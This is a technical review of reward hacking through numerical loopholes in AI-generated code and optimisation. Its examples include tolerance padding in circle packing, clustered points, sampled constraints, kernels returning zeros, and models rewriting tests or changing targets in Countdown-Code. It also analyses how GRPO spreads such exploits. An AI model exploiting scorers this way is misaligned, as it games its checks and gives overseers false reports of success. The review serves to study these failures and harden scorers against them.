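The best-known case of a program gaining score through overflow long predates code-writing language models. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to write control software for brakes that stop aircraft on a runway or carrier deck. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Lehman and colleagues retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

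Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bugs, so Feldt suspected the simulator. The controllers applied so much force that the simulator's calculation overflowed and sometimes registered the force as zero. The simulator then calculated no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and the controller received a perfect score.

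Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but their description of numbers that "roll-over" to zero fits integer overflow better. Standard floating-point arithmetic would have given infinity, which exceeds any force limit. The simulator may have converted the force to an integer.

The scoring rules described in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) penalized exceeding 360 kilonewtons in the cable or 2.8 g on the pilot, with similar limits for the hook and the stopping distance. A force falsely recorded as zero would avoid all the force penalties. A NaN would have avoided them too if the program tested whether the force was above the limit, as check_a does. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) warned that the evaluation environment has to be free of errors because it is a single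 point of failure for every program the search produces.

Few comparable cases involving language models are documented. Overflow and NaN were not among the exploit types that Lin and colleagues counted. *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write scientific-computing kernels, reports two reward hacks that both relied on special properties of the inputs. In one, the agents had to find shortest paths through a network, but so many links had a length of zero that every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this, and their code ran at 24 to 78 times the maximum speed the researchers had calculated.

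PyTorch's guards probably explain part of this, since a kernel that returns NaN or infinity for ordinary inputs fails any KernelBench-style check that uses allclose. Custom scorers for program search may be more vulnerable because they often use handwritten comparisons.

The hidden NaNs that Shah and Shrestha found aren't clear examples of reward gained this way. The original tests contained no NaNs, so a kernel that hides NaNs would have scored about the same as one that passes them on. Leaving out the subtraction in softmax is more likely to gain reward, because it can save time and the usual test inputs never expose it.

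## Solver tolerances and discretised constraints in optimisation tasks

In some tasks, the candidate program returns a construction or a plan, such as an arrangement of circles or a delivery schedule, and there is no reference output to match. The scorer measures how good the solution is and checks that it obeys the constraints. Because computed numbers contain rounding errors, many scorers count a constraint as satisfied if the solution breaks it by no more than a small amount, called the feasibility tolerance.

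In an optimisation task, violating a constraint slightly can raise the score directly, because the constraints limit the score. A slightly wrong kernel, by contrast, usually gains nothing unless the error saves time. Suppose the task is to maximise x + y, where neither may exceed 1, and the scorer allows violations of 0.001. The best accepted answer is then 2.002 instead of 2, and an optimiser that uses the scorer's tolerance will find it by setting both variables to 1.001.

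### Packing 26 circles

The best-documented example asks for 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, with the largest possible sum of radii. With a tolerance of t, the scorer requires

distance between centres i and j ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ − t,

and lets each circle stick out of the square by at most t.

Adding t/2 to every radius in a valid packing makes circles that touched each other overlap by t, and circles that touched a wall extend past it by t/2. The packing still passes because both violations are within the tolerance t. This increases the sum of the 26 radii by 13t, or 0.000013 at t = 10⁻⁶.

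An optimiser can gain a little more, because circles may cross the walls by a full t. Subtracting t/2 from every radius turns any accepted packing into a strictly valid one in a square of side 1 + t. The larger square adds about 2.6t, which together with the subtracted amounts makes the greatest possible gain about 15.6t, or 0.0000156.

Gains this small would not matter in most engineering problems, but recent records for this packing differ in the fourth to seventh decimal places. Several of them came from evolutionary program search with prompted models. Systems of this kind include Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, its open-source imitation OpenEvolve, and Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) added reinforcement learning to the same kind of search.

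| Result | Tolerance | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, published packing | 0 | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 10⁻⁶ | 2.635983099 |
| The same packing with every radius reduced by 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 2.635982839 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run under a strict check | 0 | 2.635977709 |
| ThetaEvolve, best run with training | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359857 |
| ThetaEvolve, record for the strict problem | 0 | 2.63598308 |

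The two papers give different tolerances for ShinkaEvolve. Wang and colleagues give 10⁻⁷ and quote a score of 2.635983283. Lange and colleagues report that their main run used OpenEvolve's checking script, which allows 10⁻⁶. They are the better authority on their own run, and the table uses their scores. The figures from Wang and colleagues may describe a different version of the code, or the score may be a mistake, since they also list ShinkaEvolve's result as 2.63598283, which matches the strict score.

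The disagreement hardly affects the result. Shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁸ made the packing strictly valid, so no two circles had overlapped by more than about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 2% of the scorer's tolerance.

ShinkaEvolve's program did not use the scorer's full tolerance. It refined its packings with SLSQP, a standard optimisation routine that looks for a solution that satisfies the constraints it is given. If the program states the true constraints, the solution violates them only by the routine's own small errors. A program can use the full tolerance if it includes that tolerance in the problem it solves, or if the search finds by trial that slightly larger circles still pass.

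### Which differences are larger than the allowance

ShinkaEvolve's strict score beats AlphaEvolve's published score by 0.00012, about nine times the 0.000013 that a program could gain by using the full tolerance. The tolerance therefore could not have produced the difference.

The comparison is less fair to AlphaEvolve than it looks. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain that the published packing was simplified, with truncated numbers, because earlier records gave only three decimal places. A short later run of AlphaEvolve beat the refinements other researchers had made in the meantime. Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Wang and colleagues note that their packing, unlike AlphaEvolve's, is asymmetric.

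ShinkaEvolve's main run scored 0.0000054 more than its separate strict run. That gap is smaller than the allowance, so it could have come from the slack alone. But the main run was still ahead by 0.0000051 after the repair shrank the radii, so it had found a better packing.

ThetaEvolve's strict record is only 0.00000024 above ShinkaEvolve's strict score. Lange and colleagues lost 0.00000026 by shrinking each of their circles by 10⁻⁸, so the improvement is smaller than their safety margin. Wang and colleagues say the two packings look alike. They may well be the same packing, with the circles shrunk by different amounts.

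### Training a model on the tolerant version

Wang and colleagues trained their models against the check with the 10⁻⁶ tolerance. In the main experiment, an open model with 8 billion parameters made 16 attempts at rewriting each of 32 earlier programs at every step. A valid packing earned a reward equal to its sum of radii, and an invalid one earned −0.1. The researchers trained for 65 steps with three random seeds and compared the results with 100 steps of the same search without training.

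The three runs with training averaged 2.6359840, and the three without it averaged 2.6359541. The difference of 0.00003 is about twice the maximum the tolerance could contribute, so it reflects better packings, although three runs per group is a small sample.

The difference between the best runs is much less convincing. The best trained run scored 2.6359857 and the best untrained one 2.6359834, a difference well within the allowance. The trained run's score is also 0.0000026 above the strict record, which is exactly what 26 circles would gain if every radius were 10⁻⁷ too large. The average implies that the other two trained runs scored about 2.6359831 or 2.6359832, close to the strict record, so one of the three trained runs appears to have gained noticeably from the tolerance.

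These scores don't show whether the model wrote a program that padded the radii or an optimisation routine stopped with constraints slightly violated. Wang and colleagues shrink the circles before making claims about the strict problem, and they don't present the inflated score as a record. They also point out that their packings would still beat AlphaEvolve's published one if every radius were 10⁻⁶ smaller.

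Using the whole allowance raises the reward by about 0.0005%, so it probably has little influence early in training, when attempts differ by much more. It could matter later if most attempts in a group reach the same packing, because their scores may then differ mainly in how much of the allowance they use.

Setting the tolerance to zero can instead penalise valid packings. Many circles touch in a good packing, and fp64 rounding can make them appear to overlap by around 10⁻¹⁶. Under the reward above, that would turn a score of 2.636 into −0.1. Lange and colleagues found that their search needed more samples under the strict check, and recommend searching with a relaxed check and repairing the result afterwards.

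That is sensible advice for a search whose final answer someone will repair by hand. In training, the scorer can make the repair every time by finding the largest violation, shrinking all 26 radii by that amount and using the new sum as the reward. Breaking every constraint by v raises the original sum by at most 15.6v, but the repair then subtracts 26v, so the violation lowers the reward. Tiny rounding errors barely change the reward, and the search still has a smooth score to improve.

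### Nearly equal distances

A tolerance can do much more damage when a family of degenerate solutions falls within it. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, gives an example in a blog post of 5 November 2025.

The problem, posed by Paul Erdős, is whether a convex polygon can exist in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve responded by placing many of the vertices in almost the same location.

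Eight points in two tight clusters of four show why this works. From any point in one cluster, the four points in the other are all almost the same distance away. If each cluster is 10⁻¹² wide, those distances agree to about twelve decimal places. Tightening the tolerance only forces the points in each cluster closer together, until the computer can no longer distinguish them.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a score that removes the incentive. They rescale the polygon so that its largest distance is 1, measure how much the four distances from a vertex that are closest to equal differ from their average, and divide by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

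Dividing by the square of the spacing removes any gain from clustering. Suppose neighbouring points in a cluster are a distance s apart, and both clusters lie perpendicular to the line that joins them. The distances between the clusters then differ by only about s². Dividing by s would leave an error of about s, which still shrinks to zero as the points come together, whereas dividing by s² leaves an error that doesn't shrink.

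AlphaEvolve used this score to find polygons in which every vertex is the same distance from three others, but mathematicians already knew that such polygons exist. It found none in which every vertex is the same distance from four others. The original verifier would have accepted the clustered points as a solution to an open problem.

Georgiev and colleagues added similar safeguards to other problems in the same paper. In one, the goal is to find infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another, so every two of their axes must be exactly 2 apart. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a quantity that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, so for nearly parallel cylinders it divides one tiny, inaccurate number by another. They required all the contacts to occur inside a cube of side 100, which excludes pairs that touch only far away.

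In a problem about convex polygons among scattered points, the score was minus infinity whenever two points were too close together or three points were almost in line. This guard can reject a valid answer that contains a very thin triangle, but that is usually acceptable when the search only needs to find one good example.

### Constraints checked only at sample points

Some constraints apply at infinitely many points. A function may have to be positive everywhere, or a moving object may have to stay inside a corridor at every moment. A scorer often checks such a constraint only at a finite set of points or times.

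Suppose a function must be positive between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.01 at every one of those points and −0.99 halfway between them. It passes comfortably, and a tolerance of zero would not change the verdict. A grid ten times finer catches this function but misses the one with 100πx in place of 10πx.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws like this one. Their examples include verifiers that replaced a global constraint, such as positivity, with a discrete version, and unreliable answers from cheap language models used in some tasks. Selection alone can produce these exploits, because a program scores higher if it happens to return a function that dips below zero between the checked points.

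A sampled check can be made reliable if there is a known limit on how fast the function can change. With sample points a distance h apart, no point is more than h/2 from a sample. If the slope never exceeds L in size, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below the nearest sampled value. The scorer should therefore require every sampled value to be at least Lh/2, which is 0.05 for a slope of 1 and a spacing of 0.1. This margin makes the check stricter, so it rejects some positive functions that come close to zero, though a finer grid rejects fewer of them.

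Tao describes the same approach for the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner in a corridor. If the scorer checks the sofa's position only at certain times, a shape can cut through the corner between checks. The researchers instead counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. One way to prove this is to limit how far any point can travel between checks. If the limit is 0.001, a point that is at least 0.001 from the walls at each check never touches them. With this conservative scoring, AlphaEvolve found the known optimal sofa and new designs for variants of the problem.

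### Exploits in numerical integration

A scorer that computes an integral from samples has the same weakness. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, the score was one integral divided by the square of another. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

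For example, if a function is small at the sample points used for the lower integral and large between them, the computed integral is too small and the ratio too large. The proven limit made these scores easy to recognise as false. In an open problem without a known limit nearby, the same error could be mistaken for a discovery.

The researchers say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of equal, fixed width. A computer can integrate these by adding up rectangles. The integrals in this group of problems compare a function with a shifted copy of itself, and for step functions they change linearly as the shift moves from one multiple of the step width to the next. Their largest and smallest values therefore occur at those multiples, so a finite number of checks covers every possible shift. The restriction makes the search less general,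 but it removes the gap between the samples and the true constraint.

Tao reports that letting the candidate choose how finely to discretise a problem worked well in several problems, provided the score included a pessimistic estimate of the resulting error. A second method of calculation also helps, because a shape that exploits one method is unlikely to produce an error of the same size in the other. For a problem about the area of overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues used a geometry library and then validated the constructions by sampling points.

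None of this helps if the formula itself is wrong. The goal in one of the step-function problems is to minimise a quantity that depends on the largest absolute value in a list. Wang and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's code took the largest value and then its absolute value. For a list that runs from −5 to 1, the code returns 1 instead of 5, so it doesn't penalise large negative values.

Under the intended formula, AlphaEvolve's function scores substantially worse than its reported 1.4557. Georgiev and colleagues list the two formulas as separate problems and give AlphaEvolve's results as 1.4557 for one and 1.4688 for the other. Wang and colleagues corrected the formula before training on the problem, and their best score was 1.4930. A tighter tolerance would not have exposed this fault, because the code accurately computed the wrong quantity.

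### Penalties in place of limits

Some scorers have no tolerance but apply a penalty that grows with the violation, which can still reward small violations. For example, if a program minimises x, which must be at least 1, and the scorer adds a penalty of 1,000 · (1 − x)² when x is too small, the best score occurs at x = 0.9995. Close to the limit, the squared penalty is smaller than the reduction in x.

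A penalty of 1,000 · (1 − x) avoids this problem because the penalty for each unit of violation is a thousand times the gain, so the best answer is exactly 1. Georgiev and colleagues packed hexagons, cubes and other shapes using a penalty for overlapping area. They chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement would contain an overlap.

Penalties help a search tell invalid solutions apart: a packing with one small overlap scores better than one with many large overlaps, while a strict limit gives both the same failing score. A scorer can use a penalty during the search and still require a repaired, valid solution before it records a result.

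For some problems a tiny remaining error is harmless. In the kissing-number problem, the task is to place as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues accepted arrangements with a total error below about 10⁻²⁰, because a mathematical argument then guarantees that an exact arrangement exists nearby. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, is therefore a real result.

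### Yes-or-no decisions in mixed-integer solvers

Many planning tasks combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no decisions. A candidate usually passes such a problem to a mixed-integer solver, which searches for the best plan in which certain variables are whole numbers. These solvers have an integrality tolerance, which is how far a variable may be from a whole number and still count as one. Gurobi and CPLEX, two widely used commercial solvers, set it to 10⁻⁵ by default.

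Suppose x is the number of units shipped from a warehouse, and y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. A common way to forbid shipments from a closed warehouse is

x ≤ 1,000,000 · y.

Suppose an optimisation model includes the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000y, where x is the number of units a warehouse ships and y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. If y is 1, the limit is too high to matter, and if y is 0, x must be 0. But the solver also accepts y = 0.00001 as zero, which allows x to be 10. If opening the warehouse costs $50,000, the plan includes only 50 cents of that cost. When the candidate program rounds y for its report, the result is a closed warehouse that ships ten units.

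The constraint holds exactly for the unrounded numbers, so a stricter feasibility tolerance doesn't help. The large multiplier is the main cause. If the warehouse can never ship more than 500 units, x ≤ 500 · y enforces the same rule and lets only 0.005 units through. A model that writes 1,000,000 may be copying a common habit from textbooks, where any sufficiently large number works.

A scorer can catch the error by rounding every yes-or-no variable and checking the constraints again. In the example, the constraint becomes 10 ≤ 0, which fails. Rejecting the candidate may be too harsh, because its program could be a reasonable formulation that ran into a solver default. The scorer can instead hold the rounded decisions fixed and solve again for the remaining quantities. The plan then has to either open the warehouse and pay for it or ship nothing.

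The scorer also shouldn't rely on the solver's report that a plan is feasible. Ordinary constraints have a default tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in both solvers, in whatever units the program uses. For a budget in dollars, that is a ten-thousandth of a cent, but it becomes a million dollars if the candidate states the budget in trillions of dollars. A candidate can also loosen the solver's tolerances with one line of code. The scorer can avoid both problems by checking the final plan in the task's original units, with a tolerance that the candidate can't change.

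In a related task, a model translates a word problem into a form a solver can handle. A natural reward runs the solver and compares the best value it finds with a known answer, but very different programs can produce nearly the same value. A program that does not require whole numbers of trucks might get a profit of 1,004 where the right answer is 1,000. It passes at a relative tolerance of 1%, although its plan uses fractions of trucks. A program that omits a constraint passes even at zero tolerance if the constraint does not change the best plan for the particular numbers in the problem.

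An extremely strict comparison would fail correct programs. By default, Gurobi and CPLEX stop once they have proved that a solution is within 0.01% of the best possible one, so a correct program can return a value that is off by up to that much. The scorer can set a smaller tolerance, which makes the solver take longer, and can run the program on several sets of input data to expose missing constraints.

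### Time steps in simulations

Simulations replace continuous time with short steps, and this also produces errors that a candidate can exploit. Consider a weight on a spring without friction. Its total energy should stay constant. The simplest method, explicit Euler, computes the new position from the old velocity and the new velocity from the old position:

x_new = x + h·v
v_new = v − h·ω²·x,

where h is the time step and ω is the spring's frequency in radians per unit of time. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². If we put the new values into that expression, the mixed terms cancel and leave

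v_new² + ω²·x_new² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²).

With hω = 0.1, every step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, or about 16 swings, the energy is about 21,000 times too large and the weight swings about 145 times as far as it should. Rounding contributes almost nothing to this error, and the simulation would behave the same way with unlimited precision.

If the reward is the distance that the weight travels, a controller that does nothing gets an excellent score. As with the aircraft brakes described earlier, the fault is in the simulator, and the search only has to find controllers that benefit from it. Computing the new velocity first and using it to update the position fixes most of the problem. Each step still takes the same amount of arithmetic, and the energy stays within about 10% of its starting value.

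When the candidate writes the simulation, a reward for speed encourages long time steps, because doubling the step roughly halves the running time. The scorer can test for this by running the simulation again with half the step. In the spring example, halving the step reduces the energy growth over the same period from 21,000-fold to about 150-fold. A change that large means the result mostly reflects the method's error.

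## What reinforcement learning does with a faulty check

A benchmark that wrongly accepts one kernel in a thousand overstates a model's success rate by 0.1 percentage points. The same mistake can do far more damage in training, because each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the model writes the faulty kernel slightly more often after one update, the scorer can reward it more often before the next.

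A model can learn an exploit that starts out rare. If 1% of its responses to a task contain the exploit, about 15% of groups of 16 responses will include at least one that does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that the model can learn the exploit from the rewards alone, without seeing the scorer's code.

### The group-relative advantage

Kevin and many other models were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares responses to the same task. It gives response i an advantage of

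Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the response's reward. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

Suppose a model writes eight kernels for one task. Seven are correct and run 1.2 times as fast as the reference. The eighth is wrong but passes the check with a speedup of 283, like the softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output. Kevin's formula gives each correct kernel a reward of 1.5 and the exploit a reward of 283.3. The mean is 36.7 and the standard deviation is 93.2, so the exploit's advantage is 2.65 and each correct kernel's is −0.38.

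If the scorer caps speedups at 3, the exploit's reward falls to 3.3, the mean to 1.725 and the standard deviation to 0.595, but the exploit's advantage is still 2.65. When one response beats n − 1 tied ones, its advantage is always √(n − 1), here √7, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. The advantage would be the same even with a cap of 1.21.

The exploit causes the update to make all seven correct kernels less likely. Otherwise, all eight kernels would have received the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

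The same arithmetic explains why Baronio and colleagues blame advantage normalisation for reinforcing hacks on hard tasks. If 15 kernels fail and the sixteenth just calls PyTorch, the sixteenth gets a reward of only 1.3, but its advantage is √15, or 3.87, the same as a legitimate kernel that ran 100 times as fast would get in its place.

As an exploit spreads, its advantage shrinks, and the advantage of each remaining correct kernel becomes more negative. With seven exploits and one slower correct kernel, each exploit has an advantage of 0.38 and the correct kernel has −2.65. Once all eight are equally fast exploits, every advantage is zero, and the task provides no training signal to move the model back toward correct kernels.

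GRPO limits how much it changes the model at each update. In Baronio and colleagues' version, the training objective stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.28 times its old value. If the probability grew by that factor at every update, an exploit the model chooses 1% of the time would pass 50% after 16 updates. Real growth is usually slower, because the exploit would have to appear in every batch and outscore the other samples each time.

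### What a cap on the reward does

A cap is more useful when the correct kernels differ in speed. Suppose the seven correct kernels have speedups of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and the eighth is the same exploit. The table gives the advantages of four of the eight kernels. In the last column, a better check rejects the exploit and gives it a reward of zero.

| Kernel | No cap | Speedup capped at 3 | Exploit rejected |
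|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.6× | −0.384 | −1.17 | −0.66 |
| Correct, 1.2× | −0.378 | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| Correct, 1.8× | −0.372 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| Exploit, 283× | 2.646 | 2.24 | −2.11 |

Without a cap on the reward, the exploit inflates the standard deviation so much that the fastest and slowest correct kernels get nearly the same negative advantage. With the cap, the model can still learn that a kernel scoring 1.8 is better than one scoring 0.6. But the exploit keeps most of its advantage, which becomes negative only if the check rejects the exploit.

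A cap does weaken the exploit in training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. They capped the speedup at 3 to limit the effect of timing errors, and noted that larger speedups are uncommon. Their algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example with seven tied kernels, the cap would reduce the exploit's advantage from 281.8 to 1.8.

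*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes a smoother limit, a logistic function that keeps the reward from exceeding 1. At the default setting, a correct kernel with a speedup of 1.2 gets about 0.60, and an exploit with a speedup of 283 gets about 1.00. The exploit's reward is still higher, but only by about 0.4. If the training algorithm then divided the differences from the group's mean reward by the standard deviation, the exploit's advantage in a group with seven tied kernels would again be 2.65.

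A cap also doesn't affect exploits with believable speedups. The chunked softmax kernel described earlier had a speedup of only 1.741, so a cap of 3 would leave its reward unchanged.

### Random errors and learnable errors

Whether a faulty check ruins training depends on more than how often it is wrong. Some errors are random: the scorer misjudges a certain fraction of correct and wrong responses, whatever those responses contain. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case with a quantity called Youden's index,

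J = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted).

If a check accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. A correct response then earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 under a perfect check, so the model still improves but more slowly. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training favours wrong responses.

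Experiments broadly support this theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a run in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were inverted. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted, even though J was still 0.4, so the theory doesn't predict every model's behaviour.

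Other errors depend on something the model can learn to produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on simple arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model solved 85.6% of tasks on the first attempt when the checker was accurate. This fell to 0.6% when the word "python" could get a wrong answer accepted, and levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger gained and how often the model already produced it.

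Most numerical loopholes are learnable because they earn reward consistently. A softmax kernel that returns zeros passes KernelBench's check on every draw of the inputs, so it is always rewarded. The reward is noisier for a kernel whose error is close to the tolerance. If such a kernel has an 80% chance of passing on each of five independent inputs, it passes all five only 33% of the time.

J can therefore make a numerical check look safer than it is. In *Measuring the Checker*, KernelBench's official check caught 91% of the planted arithmetic faults. If it also accepted every correct kernel, J would be 0.91, a high score, whether or not the missed 9% included a kernel that is both easy to write and very fast.

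Gupta and Joshi point out that audits usually measure a checker's error rate on a fixed set of responses. But training changes the responses, so an exploit that was rare in the audit may become common.

### When wrong programs didn't take over

An error that a model can learn doesn't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard set of programming problems. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and 400 training steps.

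The original tests rewarded many wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong was already at its long-run level in the first steps and didn't grow, even when training continued to twice as many steps. On new tasks, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points below the other model.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and didn't teach it to exploit the tests. The untrained models had produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about half had real bugs. The rest failed because of problems with the tests.

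This reassuring result may not carry over to kernels. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned the same reward as a correct one, so a model that could solve the task gained nothing by getting it wrong. When the reward includes speed, a wrong kernel that skips work can earn more than any correct kernel. The models were also small, and Zhang claims nothing about larger models or much longer runs.

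Some training runs with binary rewards have collapsed too. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs in which a language model judged mathematics answers as right or wrong. Five collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers, a habit that was established within about 170 steps. The empty answer is the closest analogue to a kernel that returns zeros, because it takes no effort and the judge often accepts it.

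### What kernel-training projects counted

Three projects that trained models to write kernels describe the reward hacking they saw. They list no numerical exploits, but they were not looking for any.

Baronio and colleagues' smaller model copied PyTorch, fell back on it, and sometimes defined a class that simply inherited from the reference. The researchers switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to any kernel whose code contained certain PyTorch calls or the words "try", "except" or "pass". On tasks with several operations, the stronger model also avoided difficult work by writing kernels for the easy operations and leaving the convolutions to PyTorch. The paper gives examples of these behaviors but doesn't report how often they occurred. Its checks search the code for words, so they wouldn't detect a custom kernel that computed in fp16 or skipped part of a sum.

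Liu and colleagues used a scorer that records which Triton kernels run and marks a candidate as wrong if none does. With this check on, the share of hacked kernels from their 14-billion-parameter model on KernelBench's level-2 tasks fell from about 20% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 3%. On level 1, the share was 1.7%. The next section covers an audit of the project's released data.

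The same update that spreads an exploit can therefore remove it once the exploit scores zero. In a separate comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps. But "hacked" here means no Triton kernel ran, so a kernel that ran and returned zeros for softmax would not have counted as hacked.

With this loophole closed, the models learned to write a kernel for a trivial step and leave everything else to PyTorch, which passed because a Triton kernel had run. In one example, the generated kernel accounted for only 0.014% of GPU time. Liu and colleagues responded by adding a reward for the share of GPU time spent in generated kernels and discarding many training examples where that share was low.

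*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* gives no counts for the six types of hack described earlier. None of them was numerical, but the scorer did have a numerical weakness, because it accepted a kernel if its largest absolute error was below 0.001, with no relative term. The all-zeros softmax kernel would pass here too. For outputs near 30,000, neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so a kernel whose output was one fp32 step away from the reference would fail.

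We don't know whether GPT-5 exploited this. The language model that judged the kernels could report new kinds of hacks, so it might have caught an obvious one such as returning zeros. The reward also gave speed fairly little weight. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the mean speedup over PyTorch's compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81.

### Why numerical exploits might be missing

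These projects may have missed numerical exploits because they had no independent measure of numerical correctness. Any wrong kernel whose output fell within the tolerance would have counted as a success. Lin and colleagues looked for precision downgrades in their study of prompted agents and found that they were the most common exploit.

But numerical exploits may also be harder to learn. Calling PyTorch works on almost every task, so success on one task makes the model more likely to try it on the next. Returning zeros passed only four of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined. Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 tasks for 40 steps, with eight tasks per step, so the model saw each task less than twice on average. That leaves little opportunity to reinforce an exploit that works on only a few tasks.

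Precision downgrades are more likely to spread, because rounding the inputs to fp16 can speed up many matrix products. The model can also try this without being given the tolerance. If a numerical exploit comes to dominate a training run, this seems the most likely one.

No published run seems to have tracked numerical exploits over training steps. Researchers could track them by saving kernels throughout training and retesting them with a stricter check that doesn't affect the reward. If the share of passing kernels that fail the stricter check rises, the model is probably learning to exploit the looser one. Researchers would get stronger evidence from Zhang's design, which is to train one copy of a model with a loose tolerance and another with a tight one, then test both in the same way.

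### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

About 20% of the model's kernels in *Dr. Kernel* were already hacks when reinforcement learning began. The model had first learned through supervised training to imitate GPT-5's attempts at about 8,000 kernel tasks. Its tendency to hack must have come from that stage or from its original training.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how such a habit develops, though its testbed doesn't involve numerical precision. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the test file. It can therefore cheat by changing the target or making the test always return "True". The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original problem, but didn't use that result in the reward.

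The training data started as 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The 15,599 solutions that passed the test were kept, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. Other models trained on this data before starting reinforcement learning.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were among the six that didn't, but they did learn to cheat when they were first given supervised training on contaminated data. They began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating, and their cheating rates later peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, even after training on contaminated data.

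The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target instead. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, another programming benchmark, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that a monitoring model classed as cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

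Removing the cheats from the supervised data kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the best performance on the real task. The original filter had failed because it used the same faulty test that the model later exploited.

Kernel datasets can have the same problem. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 62,153 kernels for AMD GPUs and used them for supervised training before reinforcement learning. By default, its output check set both tolerances to 0.0001, which would let the all-zeros softmax kernel into the dataset.

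Numerical faults may not spread as easily as the cheats in *Countdown-Code*. Rewriting a test looks much the same in every task, but a kernel that sums too few terms looks like ordinary code, and the same mistake may not pass the check in other tasks. Still, a stricter check takes much less compute at this stage than during reinforcement learning, because each kernel in the dataset needs testing only once.

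## How often reward is earned this way

The share of reward that comes from numerical loopholes is the number of wrong candidates that gained reward through such a loophole, divided by the number of all rewarded candidates. To measure this share for training, both counts must come from a model as it is being trained, because an exploit that is rare in a prompted model can become common after a few hundred updates.

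The studies described so far each give only part of the answer. Lin and colleagues counted precision downgrades in 6.4% of submissions, but those submissions came from prompted agents. Liu and colleagues followed a model through training, but they counted kernels that never ran. They also found hacks of this kind in about 10% of the level-1 kernels written by AutoTriton, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning. The circle-packing runs by Wang and colleagues combined training with a numerical loophole, but the only indication of how often the loophole earned reward comes from the scores of the final packings.

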